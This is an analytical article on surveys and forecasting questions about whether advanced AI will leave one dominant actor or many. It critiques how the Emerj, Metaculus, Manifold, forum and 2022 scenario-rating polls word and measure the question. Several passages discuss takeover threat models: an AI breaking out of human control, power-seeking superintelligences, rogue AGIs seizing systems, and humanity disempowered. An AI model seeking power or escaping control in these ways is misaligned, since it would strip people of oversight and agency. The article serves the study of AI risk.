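# Surveys on whether advanced AI will leave one dominant actor or many

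## What a question about one or many dominant AI actors is asking

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about who will hold power once machines match or exceed human ability at most intellectual work. Some expect a unipolar outcome, in which one actor, such as a company, state or AI system, holds dominant power. Others expect power to stay spread among many actors, roughly as it is now. This would be a multipolar outcome, in which several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest.

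A few surveys have asked whether advanced AI will leave one dominant actor or many. Their respondents were AI researchers, specialists in AI safety (the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm) and readers of online forums. Many more surveys have asked how fast AI will improve, and commentators often infer from the answers how power will be distributed. A polarity question is any survey question whose answers distinguish one dominant actor from several. These questions can be hard to interpret because "one dominant actor" has several possible meanings, and a respondent can expect one of them and reject another without contradiction.

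### Singletons and decisive leads

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can stop any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain must include everyone within reach, so a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed nearby.

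Bostrom uses "singleton" much more broadly than the word suggests. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. (Superintelligence means a general intelligence far better than the best human minds in every important field.) He also counted a world in which all advanced cultures converge on the same basic values, since they would then act as one agency. A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. All the variants can solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid arms races.

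This breadth affects how survey answers should be read. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom contrasted a singleton with a multipolar outcome, but he also distinguished it from a small group capturing the future. He pointed out that one can oppose rule by a small group and still favor a singleton. Someone who expects a binding world federation in which billions of people have a vote should answer yes to "Will there be a singleton?" but might well answer no to "Will one actor dominate everybody else?"

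A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could take over the world, whether or not it does, so it can exist before the world order has changed. Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability), defines it in much the same way, as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The note suggests that a project with such a lead might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Its author calls this speculative.

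### Takeoff speed and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group. Surveys of researchers often measure takeoff from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a human-level milestone whose definition varies between surveys.

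Behind the categories is a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of the effort behind its further improvement. After that, making the system smarter also increases optimization power, which makes the system smarter still.

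Grace illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover with a hypothetical example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. The feedback would be real but negligible, with the next round of improvements arriving about 1.0005 times as fast.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress caused by a strong feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, describes the extreme version. An easily modifiable machine, the "seed AI", designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one still. Each cycle takes less time than the one before, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours.

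Takeoff speed refers to how long a takeoff lasts, while an intelligence explosion is a mechanism that could drive one, so neither implies the other. A takeoff could be fast with hardly any self-improvement if one missing insight made existing components work together. Or AI systems could do nearly all AI research while progress stayed slow, because each step was much harder than the last.

Neither term specifies how many actors hold power. But in the 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote of a transition that might be "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar", and many later writers have also paired speed with polarity. The pairing depends on an empirical claim, roughly that a leader who pulls away quickly leaves rivals no time to catch up. Someone can accept both definitions and still reject that claim.

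### Four events that the questions run together

A respondent who reads a question about one dominant AI actor may have any of these events in mind:

- One project builds advanced AI before anyone else.
- One actor could dominate the world, because it has a decisive strategic advantage.
- One actor does dominate the world, and its dominance lasts.
- Only one advanced AI system exists, as opposed to many.

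Being the first to build human-level AI, or the only one to have it for a time, doesn't necessarily make a company dominant. Suppose a company builds the first such AI in January, when nobody else is close. It has the only one for most of the year, but by December four rivals have systems just as good. At no point in between could the company have overpowered even its own government, and nobody else could have dominated either. Forethought lists a similar scenario among those that might follow the first AGI: progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments adapt without much difficulty.

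Suppose five companies in one country reach human-level AI in the same month. Their government takes over all five, bans private development, and uses the AI systems to stop every other state from building its own. Thirty years later, it runs thousands of AI systems, some of which monitor the others. This world is completely unipolar because one government controls all the advanced AI, even though several companies developed it first and many systems exist.

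Bostrom has discussed both halves of that second case. In the openness paper, he considered the hope that many AI systems might keep one another in check, and replied that, if so, it might be better for a single actor to create them all, since that actor could keep them balanced in capability. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) described a scheme that works with either one leading AGI company or several. In both versions, a host government keeps the right to block products or halt development. Competition among several companies weakens each company's control over how AI affects the world, but it doesn't determine how much power the government above them has, so the number of developers is a poor measure of how many actors hold power.

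An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without dominating the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence with the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. By its account, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while the United States could still win outright, but the American government did not attack.

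The advantage may not have been decisive. When one reader of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next instalment of the reading group, used the same example, another objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that destroying a few of its cities would have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. So people disagree about who could have dominated even in a well-documented historical case, and a survey respondent has to make the same judgment about a future one.

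A leading AI project might also gain the power to dominate and then give it up. Forethought mentions two ways to do this: releasing the models openly, or giving the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to political leaders. Dominating by force requires a decisive advantage, so it can be no more likely than someone getting that advantage. A singleton that forms by agreement doesn't require one, so a person could rationally think a decisive advantage unlikely and a singleton likely.

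### Rule by people and rule by an AI system

Sources also differ on who the dominant actor would be. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines a singleton as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. That excludes a dictator with obedient machines, who would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, applies "unipolar" both to a "positive" scenario, in which AI companies work closely with a government or come under its ownership, and to a "negative" one, in which an AI breaks out of human control. Two respondents could therefore both pick "unipolar" on a questionnaire, one hoping for the government scenario and the other fearing the breakout.

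The distinction roughly matches two problems that Bostrom separates. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and unwanted rule by an AI means that someone failed to solve it. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that such systems empower to use them for the common good. A human dictatorship built on AI may mean that this problem went unsolved even though engineers had solved the control problem.

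Some authors count only AI systems as actors. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. They mean systems that seek power for themselves, so their question excludes a government with thousands of obedient AIs, even though that government would be a clear case of one dominant actor.

A multipolar answer also doesn't imply that the respondent expects humans to stay in charge. Several AI systems could balance one another's power and still leave people with nothing. Bostrom compares this to the situation of the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. The existence of many competing modern humans did little to improve those species' long-term prospects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that humans could keep some influence as members of a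 coalition, as small states do. But they also accept that humanity might become a casualty of wars between AI systems.

### Three kinds of number

Even when the event is clearly defined, surveys can collect opinions about it in ways that produce very different figures. A probability is one person's degree of belief. If "one dominant actor" and "several actors" are the only options and exclude each other, that person's probabilities for them must add to 100%. A share of respondents is the fraction of people who picked an option, regardless of how confident they were. A likelihood rating is a score for how plausible one option is, given separately for each option, so the scores need not add to 100%.

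Ten imaginary people agree on what a unipolar outcome is. Six think it has a 40% chance and four think it has a 90% chance. An interviewer asks them for that probability, then asks which outcome is more likely, and finally asks them to rate how plausible each outcome is from 0 to 100.

| What the surveyor asks about one dominant actor | Each of the six | Each of the four | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
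| Probability | 40% | 90% | 60% (mean) |
| Is it the likelier outcome? | No | Yes | 40% say yes |
| Plausibility, 0 to 100 | 70 | 95 | 80 (mean) |

The same ten people, with the same beliefs, have produced 60%, 40% and 80. A journalist could truthfully report either that most respondents expect a multipolar world or that respondents on average see a 60% chance of a unipolar one. The choice of average also matters, since the median probability is 40%. Now suppose the six rate "several actors" at 80 and the four rate it at 50. The mean rating for that option is then 68, and the mean ratings for the two options add up to 148. They can total more than 100 because two incompatible futures can both seem quite plausible, and dividing 80 by 148 would not turn the rating into a probability.

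The answer also depends on what the respondent has to assume. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define their "polarity problem" as finding a conditional probability, the probability of a unipolar outcome given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. Someone who puts this at 60%, but sees only a 50% chance that such an AGI will ever exist, sees a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that such an AGI will exist and the outcome will be unipolar. Either figure could appear in a report as that person's view of whether one AI will dominate.

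In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He set no date and did not require AI to be the cause, so a world republic founded by treaty a thousand years from now would fulfill his forecast.

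## Polls that ask outright whether one AI will dominate

Few pollsters have asked directly whether one AI will dominate, and they have reached only small groups. The fullest answers are in *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, an article by the AI market research firm Emerj. The firm interviewed 32 people, whom it describes as AI researchers with PhDs, about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which computers become more intelligent than humans. The interviews probably date from about 2019 or 2020, since the article treats the rollout of 5G networks as current news and its forecast period starts in 2021.

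### Whether AI will unite or fragment

The interviewers asked whether AI will unite or fragment as it develops, and why. Emerj describes a united world as one where a single intelligence eventually coordinates the other AIs or creates new ones that are part of itself, and a fragmented world as an ecosystem of separate, evolving AIs. The article equates these with unipolar and multipolar outcomes and cites Bostrom's singleton as the model for the united world.

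People answered in their own words, and Emerj sorted the answers into three outcomes, then by reason within each outcome. About 58% of the answers were "fragmented", 21% were "united" and 21% were "neither" or "both". The article doesn't explain who sorted the answers or what rules they followed. This matters because several of the answers it quotes could fit more than one category.

The percentages don't fit 32 people, because no whole number out of 32 gives 58% or 21%. They do fit 24 answers, with 14 people for fragmented, five for united and five for neither or both. Emerj also reports 17% and 13% for two particular reasons, which would be four and three people out of 24. So eight of the interviewees probably gave no usable answer to this question. If that's right, the 14 who predicted fragmentation were a majority of those who answered but only 44% of those interviewed.

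With so few answers, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. Suppose the 24 were a random sample from a larger population of researchers. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a share in a small sample, gives these limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of answers, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the united group, $\hat p$ is 5/24 and the interval runs from about 9% to 40%. For the fragmented group, the interval runs from about 39% to 76%. This includes values below 50%, so even the majority for fragmentation could be due to chance in who answered. The article's breakdowns by expected date and type of singularity use still smaller groups.

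The real uncertainty is larger, because the firm didn't choose its interviewees at random. They include the economist Robin Hanson and the sociologist James Hughes, so "AI researchers" describes them only loosely.

Competition was the most common reason for expecting fragmentation, at 17% of all answers. Hughes thought that superintelligent machines would probably belong to big organizations such as governments and corporations, and he saw little chance of a Chinese government AI merging with one from Google or Russia. Jay Perrett said that AIs would need common goals to unite, which he thought unlikely if evolutionary pressures drive their development. Stephen Thaler expected coalitions of machines to form and dissolve, much as human tribes have. Kevin LaGrandeur expected the merging of people with AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, and thought that those who had the technology would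 try to keep it separate from everyone else's.

Another 13% of answers described AIs that communicate without merging. Daniel Berleant pointed out that independent intelligent beings have always talked to one another and stayed individuals, and saw no special reason why computers would do otherwise. Hanson argued that coordination is very hard, and that civilization is getting better at it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale.

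Most of these are reasons to think AIs wouldn't merge by agreement, but they are much weaker reasons to think one AI wouldn't outgrow or defeat the rest. Hughes's Chinese and American systems might never merge, for example, but one might still disarm the other. The question's wording may partly explain this focus on merging, since "unite" suggests a merger. An interviewee who expected one system to defeat its rivals would have had to choose "AI will unite".

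Other interviewees predicted fragmentation because they doubted one system could be good at everything. Roger Schank said AI had always been about building specialized intelligences. A program that handicaps horse races, he said, needs to know a lot about horse racing, and most of that wouldn't help it run a business. Andras Kornai expected humans to remain the best general intelligences while specialized algorithms overtook them in many fields. Miguel Martinez thought it would take many breakthroughs to build a single system that could solve any problem. Danko Nikolic saw human intelligence as one of infinitely many possible directions, and expected machines to develop in whichever ones human needs and the market favored.

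These answers predate ChatGPT and other general-purpose language models, so they carry less weight now. They also have little to do with who holds power. Emerj counts a world as fragmented if its AIs have competing goals or if they are "purpose-built for entirely different kinds of tasks", so a world where one government owned every specialized system would still count as fragmented.

Among predictions of a united AI, Emerj distinguishes between AIs that join together because it benefits them and a contest that one side wins. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and shared datasets, and so to become one superintelligence. Emerj adds that AIs might share because, if two of them exchange datasets, each ends up with both and loses nothing. Igor Baikalov thought that an intelligent system would see fragmentation as chaos and would want order,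 stability and an efficient use of resources. Merging could also remove the risk of betrayal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects both do worse than they could have because neither controls what the other does, and the problem disappears if they are effectively the same person.

Eyal Amir gave the winner-takes-all version, predicting a centralized data hub and the failure of small companies, "leaving only large companies to play". Because he expected more than one company to remain, his answer describes an oligopoly at least as well as a singleton. Putting it in another group would have lowered the united share from 21% to 17%.

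Some answers in the other groups are just as hard to place. Charles Martin expected AI to fragment as people found more kinds of problem for it to solve, and then perhaps to unify as broader solutions emerged. Peter Boltuc said that better technology leads to "putting all the pieces together", which sounds like unification. Emerj quotes both men in its discussion of fragmentation. If it counted both of them there, moving them elsewhere would leave the fragmentation group with half of the 24 answers. The "neither or both" group puts a forecast together with an answer that made none. Tijn van der Zant predicted that AI would both fragment and unite, with neither process winning, while Michael Bukatin said that he didn't know.

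### Forecasts of a singleton

Emerj's interviews show how many people expected each outcome, but not how confident they were. The closest match for probabilities is *Will transformative AI result in a singleton*, a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The question's full title adds "as opposed to a multipolar world". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The question opened on November 10, 2023, and forecasters can enter predictions until 2035. Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 2050.

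The median forecast on the Metaculus question was 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%, when 54 people had made forecasts. The median had dropped to 33% by the time 59 people had made forecasts.

The range normally covers the middle half of the forecasts. At the reading with 54 people, then, roughly a quarter of them gave 17% or less and roughly a quarter gave 74% or more. It would be a mistake to read the median of 50% as a shared judgment that the chances are even. Here are two imaginary crowds of 54 people, both of which would produce exactly those three figures:

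| Forecast | People in crowd 1 | People in crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 26 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 | 26 |
| 74% | 26 | 14 |

In crowd 1, almost everybody leans one way or the other, and the median comes from the two people who don't. In crowd 2, nearly half the forecasters are at 50%, perhaps because they have no idea. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether a community is split or mostly unsure.

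The later fall to 33% may not reflect a broad change of mind either. Suppose five new people joined with very low probabilities and nobody else changed their forecast. The median would shift from the midpoint between the 27th and 28th lowest of the original forecasts to the 25th lowest. That would lower it from 50% to 17% in crowd 1 but leave it at 50% in crowd 2. Forecasters can also revise their predictions, and the site gives recent predictions more weight, so a handful of active people can move the figure a lot. The 33% is the figure to quote because it is newer, but it is weak evidence that opinion has turned against singletons.

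The forecasts could also differ partly because "singleton" is a broad term. Forecasters who count a world republic as one should give higher probabilities than those who count only rule by an AI. The outcome may not be clear for decades, so forecasters don't get the feedback that helps them improve on questions about next month.

Metaculus' narrower question, *Will a single AI company dominate the world economy* (2024), also had 54 forecasters, but their median was much lower, at 7%, with a range from 2% to 16%. It concerns the situation five years after AGI. This result doesn't contradict the singleton forecast, because a singleton could be a government or an AI system, form more than five years after AGI, and rule without owning most of the economy. The forecasters also seem to disagree less here, perhaps because the question specifies the kind of actor, the domain and the date. But answers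 have less room to spread out when the median is near zero, so some of that agreement may be an illusion.

A third figure comes from *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, where the price stood at 64% with 18 traders. The market pays out on "yes" if a single superintelligence exists alone for long enough to become more powerful than any single government. Its creator took the question from a list by Jacy Anthis and promised to follow Anthis's clarifications when deciding the result.

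Anthis broke the question down into three events: somebody creates the first superintelligence, it becomes more powerful than any single government, and somebody creates a second one. The answer is yes if the first system overtakes every government before the second exists.

This is clearer than "unite or fragment", but it doesn't match the idea of a singleton, even though the market's title uses the word. An AI could be more powerful than the American government and still lose to an alliance of ten governments, so the market could resolve to "yes" without any one actor being dominant. It could also resolve to "no" even if one actor ends up dominant, for example if a second superintelligence appears early and the first defeats it a year later. The 64% and the 33% are probabilities of different events, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

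The traders disagreed about the terms. One of them, firstuserhere, suggested that superintelligences might each excel in different domains, with none broad enough to take control. Anthis replied that only general systems counted, because otherwise people would need a lot of ad hoc exceptions to exclude existing AIs that are vastly better than humans in a single domain. Another comment invited traders, who were already betting, to help define "superintelligence" more rigorously. The discussion seems to date from the first months of 2023, since one trader described ChatGPT as less than 20 weeks old. A market with 18 traders is also easy to move, because the price depends on how much each person stakes as well as how many agree.

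### Who builds AGI first, and which world is safer

Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites with long-running debates about AI risk, have taken part in many polls about AGI. These polls can come close to the subject without asking whether one AI or many will dominate. One set on the EA Forum covered whether to slow AI down, when AGI would arrive, and how likely doom was. It included the chance that humanity would be disempowered, but people could lose control to one AI or to many, so the answers don't show which outcome respondents expected.

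*LessWrong Poll on AGI* used Pol.is, a tool that lets anyone add a statement for others to agree or disagree with and groups people who vote alike. None of the early results its organizer reported concerns whether one actor or several would end up in power. In the closest result, most voters agreed that corporate or academic labs are likely to build AGI before any state does.

The voters on *LessWrong Poll on AGI* formed two large groups, which differed mainly over whether AGI before 2040 was more likely than not. The group that doubted this also agreed that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%. A takeover could leave one AI in charge or many, so that answer doesn't show whether voters expected a single dominant AI either. The groups also changed during voting, and one commenter had watched five merge back into two as more votes came in.

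*Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a Transpolitica survey linked to the Millennium Project, includes a question titled "Single or Many?". David Wood compiled the questions. Participants chose which of two scenarios was "likely to be safer and more stable". In scenario A, a single dominant AGI in effect operates as a world government. In scenario B, many independent AGIs of roughly equal strength keep each other in check, somewhat like the nations of medieval Europe. The six options ranged from "A is definitely better" to "B is definitely better" and included "both are equally promising" and "both are equally dangerous".

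These scenarios are better than Emerj's in one respect, because Scenario A explicitly includes several AGIs that work as a network with a single purpose, so participants couldn't choose by the number of machines alone. But AGIs hold the power in both scenarios, which leaves out a human government that rules with obedient AI systems. More importantly, participants were judging which world would be better, not which one they expected, so someone who thought A nearly inevitable could still favor B as far safer.

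A few participants offered a forecast anyway. One anonymous commenter said A would be hard to avoid if takeoff is fast. Another participant, Vid, thought unipolarity was always riskier than multipolarity, but said it wouldn't happen because no country that hosted an AGI would really give up control of it. That is a good argument that countries won't voluntarily join a world government. It's a less convincing argument that no unipolar outcome will happen, because a country that refuses to share its AGI might use it to dominate the others.

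Comments differed on whether having many AGIs would be safer. Brian Hunter feared that a person or a rogue AGI could seize the whole of a centralized system. A participant called Simon thought that if one of many AGIs went wrong, the others would presumably help to deal with it. An anonymous participant, however, expected the problems of control and alignment to persist with many AGIs, and perhaps to get worse. According to the survey's discussion section, a balance might not last if one AGI saw a chance to gain power quickly, and a rough balance among the European powers did nothing to protect the native peoples of the Americas.

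Transpolitica ran the survey in the style of a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's comments and can revise their answers in later rounds. The organizers said they wanted better arguments rather than a measure of opinion, expert or otherwise, and they selected comments for publication with that in mind. The share of published comments that favor B therefore doesn't show what share of participants favored it.

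### How much a multipolar world would lose

In the more recent *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked EA Forum readers how far they agreed with several statements about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. The three work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. One statement, posted on June 16, 2026, concerned the value of a multipolar future: "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved".

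The worry behind it is that rival actors might use up most of the future's value trying to beat one another. Paolo Bova, who commented on the poll, pointed to models of AI races in which developers cut back on safety even when they would bear much of the risk themselves. Ozzie Gooen was more hopeful because he thought halfway reasonable actors could have smart AIs negotiate for them. He thought humans would probably settle on AI solutions with 90% less value than his own ideal, but he attributed that to people's values rather than the number of powers.

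Respondents who agree with the statement may think a multipolar world is likely or unlikely. They are judging a conditional probability, P(more than 90% lost | multipolar), and can put it at 80% while giving a multipolar world only a 10% chance.

Some people considered likelihood anyway. The commenter StanislavKrym didn't expect a multipolar world to stay multipolar, and cited the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a single AI called Consensus-1 emerges. Zoe L expected fierce multipolar competition at first, followed by either a dominant winner or more cooperation. She slightly disagreed with the statement, explaining that she had averaged her short-term and long-term predictions. Her vote therefore reflects both how bad she thought competition would be and how long she expected it to last.

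The longest argument was about the word "will". PipFoweraker objected that "'Will' is not 'could'" and that bad multipolar outcomes aren't predetermined. Miles Tidmarsh replied for the organizers that they had avoided "could" because people have wildly different intuitions about what it means. They intended the scale to work as a probability: 100% agreement would mean "definitely true", and 30% disagreement would mean "probably not". If the scale is linear, and $a$ is agreement on a scale from −100 to 100, the probability is

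$$p = \frac{100 + a}{200}$$

A vote of 30% disagreement ($a = -30$) then means a probability of 35%, and a vote in the exact middle means 50%.

Dawn Drescher voted for maximum agreement and said that even this felt like an understatement because of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. She thought them vastly more likely in a multipolar world, which she said is where "we're steering", and vastly worse than the loss of 90% of value. But she also wrote that "will" implied a higher probability than she gave to s-risks, and that "might" would be more accurate. So her vote reflected how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely she thought it was. Tidmarsh agreed that s-risks "break the scale" and explained that maximum agreement was supposed to mean 100% probability. Drescher left her answers unchanged.

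Even on Tidmarsh's reading, the poll gives only a rough idea of how bad people think multipolarity would be, because the statement contains a threshold. Someone certain that multipolar worlds would lose 80% of their value should disagree completely, just like someone certain that they would lose nothing.

The group ran a second set of polls the following month. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) introduced them in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* and promised a report on the results. That report, CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*, covers only the second round, with 15 polls, 1,444 votes from forum readers, and separate answers from a panel of 14 researchers. It contains no result for the multipolarity statement.

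The criticism of the second round also applies to the June statement. Vasco Grilo, commenting on CaML's new polls, said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. He recommended clarifying each question until it was fit to publish on Metaculus, though he accepted that fewer people would then take part. He planned to put very little weight on the results. Another reader, Howie Lempel, objected to the choice of panelists. By his count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more focused on suffering, which he thought was far from typical of alignment research. CaML accepted the point and offered to move its warning about this to the top of the report.

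CaML also acknowledged that it couldn't tell neutral voters from uncertain ones, since some people skip a question when they don't know and others choose the middle of the scale. In the June poll, JulieGreen commented on the multipolarity statement that she didn't know enough to agree or disagree. If she voted in the middle, the organizers would have read her vote as a 50% probability that multipolar worlds would lose more than 90% of their value.

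## A 2022 survey that rated centralized, multipolar and decentralized AI

In 2022, three researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches staff of the US intelligence agencies, had people rate how likely advanced AI is to be centralized, multipolar or decentralized. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports average ratings of 66 out of 100 for multipolar AI, 49 for decentralized and 38 for centralized. These are likelihood ratings rather than probabilities, and "centralized" doesn't mean that anyone dominates, so the 38 shouldn't be read as a 38% chance that one actor will dominate.

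### Ratings for building scenarios

The paper describes its aim as mapping a range of plausible futures rather than predicting any particular one. It uses general morphological analysis, a method that splits a problem into dimensions and lists a few possible conditions for each. A scenario combines one condition from each dimension. One dimension is when human-level AI arrives, and its conditions are "under 20 years", "20 to 40 years" and "over 40 years". Others include takeoff speed, who builds advanced AI first, and how strong international governance is. The question of one dominant actor or many falls under a dimension called diffusion.

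The authors count 14 dimensions and 47 conditions, though their table of ratings has only 46. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which also gives the number of possible scenarios in the paper:

$$4^4 \times 3^{10} = 15{,}116{,}544$$

There were too many scenarios to read, 15 million in all, so the researchers used people's ratings to sort them. Participants rated how likely each condition was and what impact it would have if it occurred. The researchers then averaged the ratings for pairs of conditions, grouped the pairs with a clustering algorithm, and based four written scenarios on the groups. This method requires only a rough idea of which conditions are more plausible than others. Kyle Kilian, then a graduate student, wrote in *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for participants on an online forum, that the aim was to model what could happen rather than what will.

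### Who answered

The authors compiled a list of universities and research groups with programs on AI risk, large AI companies with safety teams, and organizations that study existential risk. They also approached people working in machine learning, as well as analysts of emerging technology, including some in defense and intelligence, and advertised on AI alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk. They report that some responses came from inside leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

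The researchers received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They thought fewer people finished the impact survey because it called for more speculation and value judgments. The two groups of respondents may overlap only partly, since the forum call offered a separate short form for each survey. The call also let people skip any question, so fewer than 79 may have rated a given condition.

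Participants rated their own expertise in AI safety and AI governance separately. "Basic" meant knowing the fundamentals, "intermediate" meant being knowledgeable about AI risk or governance, and "expert" meant also working actively in the field. The paper describes all selected participants as qualified, but anyone who came across the forum post could take part. The sample is best described as people interested in AI risk, some of whom work on it professionally.

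Answers from people with basic knowledge varied widely, and the paper calls their ratings somewhat haphazard. Intermediate and expert participants stayed closer to the average. The paper suggests that newcomers find extreme values appealing, while experience favors more moderate judgments. That may be right, but a small spread isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge. Experts who had no idea what would happen, and so chose "even chance" for everything, would agree perfectly.

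The comparison by expertise also covers the ratings in general, so it doesn't show whether experts agreed about centralized AI in particular. The table of results pools enthusiasts and professionals into a single average for each condition.

### What "centralized" meant

The diffusion options describe who has high-level machine intelligence when it arrives. Here, HLMI is a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks a human can, or something close to it. The paper's appendix defines the options this way:

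- Decentralized: AI systems are "widely available through open-source networks when HLMI is developed". They need few resources, which gives citizens a great deal of power.
- Multipolar: only leading companies make the discoveries, "with technological parity and resources, in several countries".
- Centralized: only one organization has the system, which is "discovered by and confined to one lab or government program". Discoveries made in a company's special program, by surprise or by accident also count.

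| Option | Likelihood rating | Impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 66 | 56 |
| Decentralized | 49 | 40 |
| Centralized | 38 | 75 |

A high impact rating means a bad effect rather than a large one. International cooperation scored 13, and an AI arms race scored 86. So participants saw centralized AI as the least likely of the three options and the most dangerous. Its rating of 75 may partly reflect a comparison with the other two, because *Scenario Mapping*, an earlier version of the form, included instructions to pick the "most" or "least" of a group when all its conditions seemed good or all seemed bad.

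The definition of "centralized" covers where the system is discovered and who holds it at first. The holder doesn't have to overpower anyone or keep its lead. A company whose rivals catch up within months would fit the definition until then, even if it never came close to dominating the world. Conversely, if leading companies in several countries reach HLMI together and one government later defeats the others, the discovery would fit the multipolar option, but the outcome would be unipolar.

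The same participants gave much higher ratings to other forms of concentrated power. Under "race dynamics", monopolization, in which technology companies buy up smaller firms and talent and gain influence over governments, averaged 63. In the extreme version, the companies become "semi-sovereign entities beyond the reach of government and international institutions". An arms race between countries seeking global dominance averaged 67. Someone could consistently rate centralized diffusion as unlikely and still expect a few companies to become more powerful than most states.

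### Why 38 is not a 38% chance

Participants chose from verbal labels, each with a range of percentages attached. Kilian took the idea from a risk-management toolkit by the research organization MITRE, but the ranges differed between versions of the form. Here are the ranges in the *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet and in *Scenario Mapping*, whose labels differ slightly:

| Label | Worksheet | Earlier form |
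|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 11–40% | 20–40% |
| Even chance | 41–60% | 40–60% |
| Somewhat likely | 61–90% | 60–80% |
| Highly likely | 91–100% | 80–95% |

On the worksheet, someone who gives centralized AI an 11% chance and someone who gives it a 40% chance should both choose "somewhat unlikely". The earlier form's instructions were also to think of likelihood as "plausibility" more than probability. The paper still gives many of the averages as percentages, including "38 percent" for centralized diffusion.

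The three ratings add up to 153, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Some participants were concerned that the conditions in several dimensions weren't mutually exclusive. In response, the authors told people to evaluate each condition independently.

Overlap between the options only partly explains the high totals. Another dimension concerned who would develop the first advanced AI. Participants gave a coalition of states 38, a single country 60, a company or research institution 70, and an individual 31. These ratings add up to 199, even though the options are nearly exclusive, since only one developer can be first. The average rating per option is about 50 both in this list and in the diffusion list. Probabilities would average 25 in a list of four and at most 33 in a list of three. Participants seem to have judged each option separately, as they were asked to.

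The coarse scale can't account for the 153 either, at least if each answer counts as the midpoint of its range on the worksheet. Suppose someone thinks the chances are 61% for multipolar, 28% for decentralized and 11% for centralized. Their answers would be "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", with midpoints of 75.5, 25.5 and 25.5. These add up to 126.5, the highest total that three probabilities adding to 100% can produce.

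A tempting repair is to divide each rating by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}$$

This gives about 43% for multipolar, 32% for decentralized and 25% for centralized. But it assumes that the three options exclude each other and cover every possibility. The second assumption is false, because two equally advanced labs in California with no rival abroad would fit none of the definitions.

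It also assumes that ratings are proportional to probabilities, so that a rating twice as high means an event twice as likely. Participants might instead have inflated every rating by the same number of points. The right correction would then be to subtract a third of the 53-point excess from each rating, which gives 48%, 31% and 20%. Nothing in the survey favors one correction over the other.

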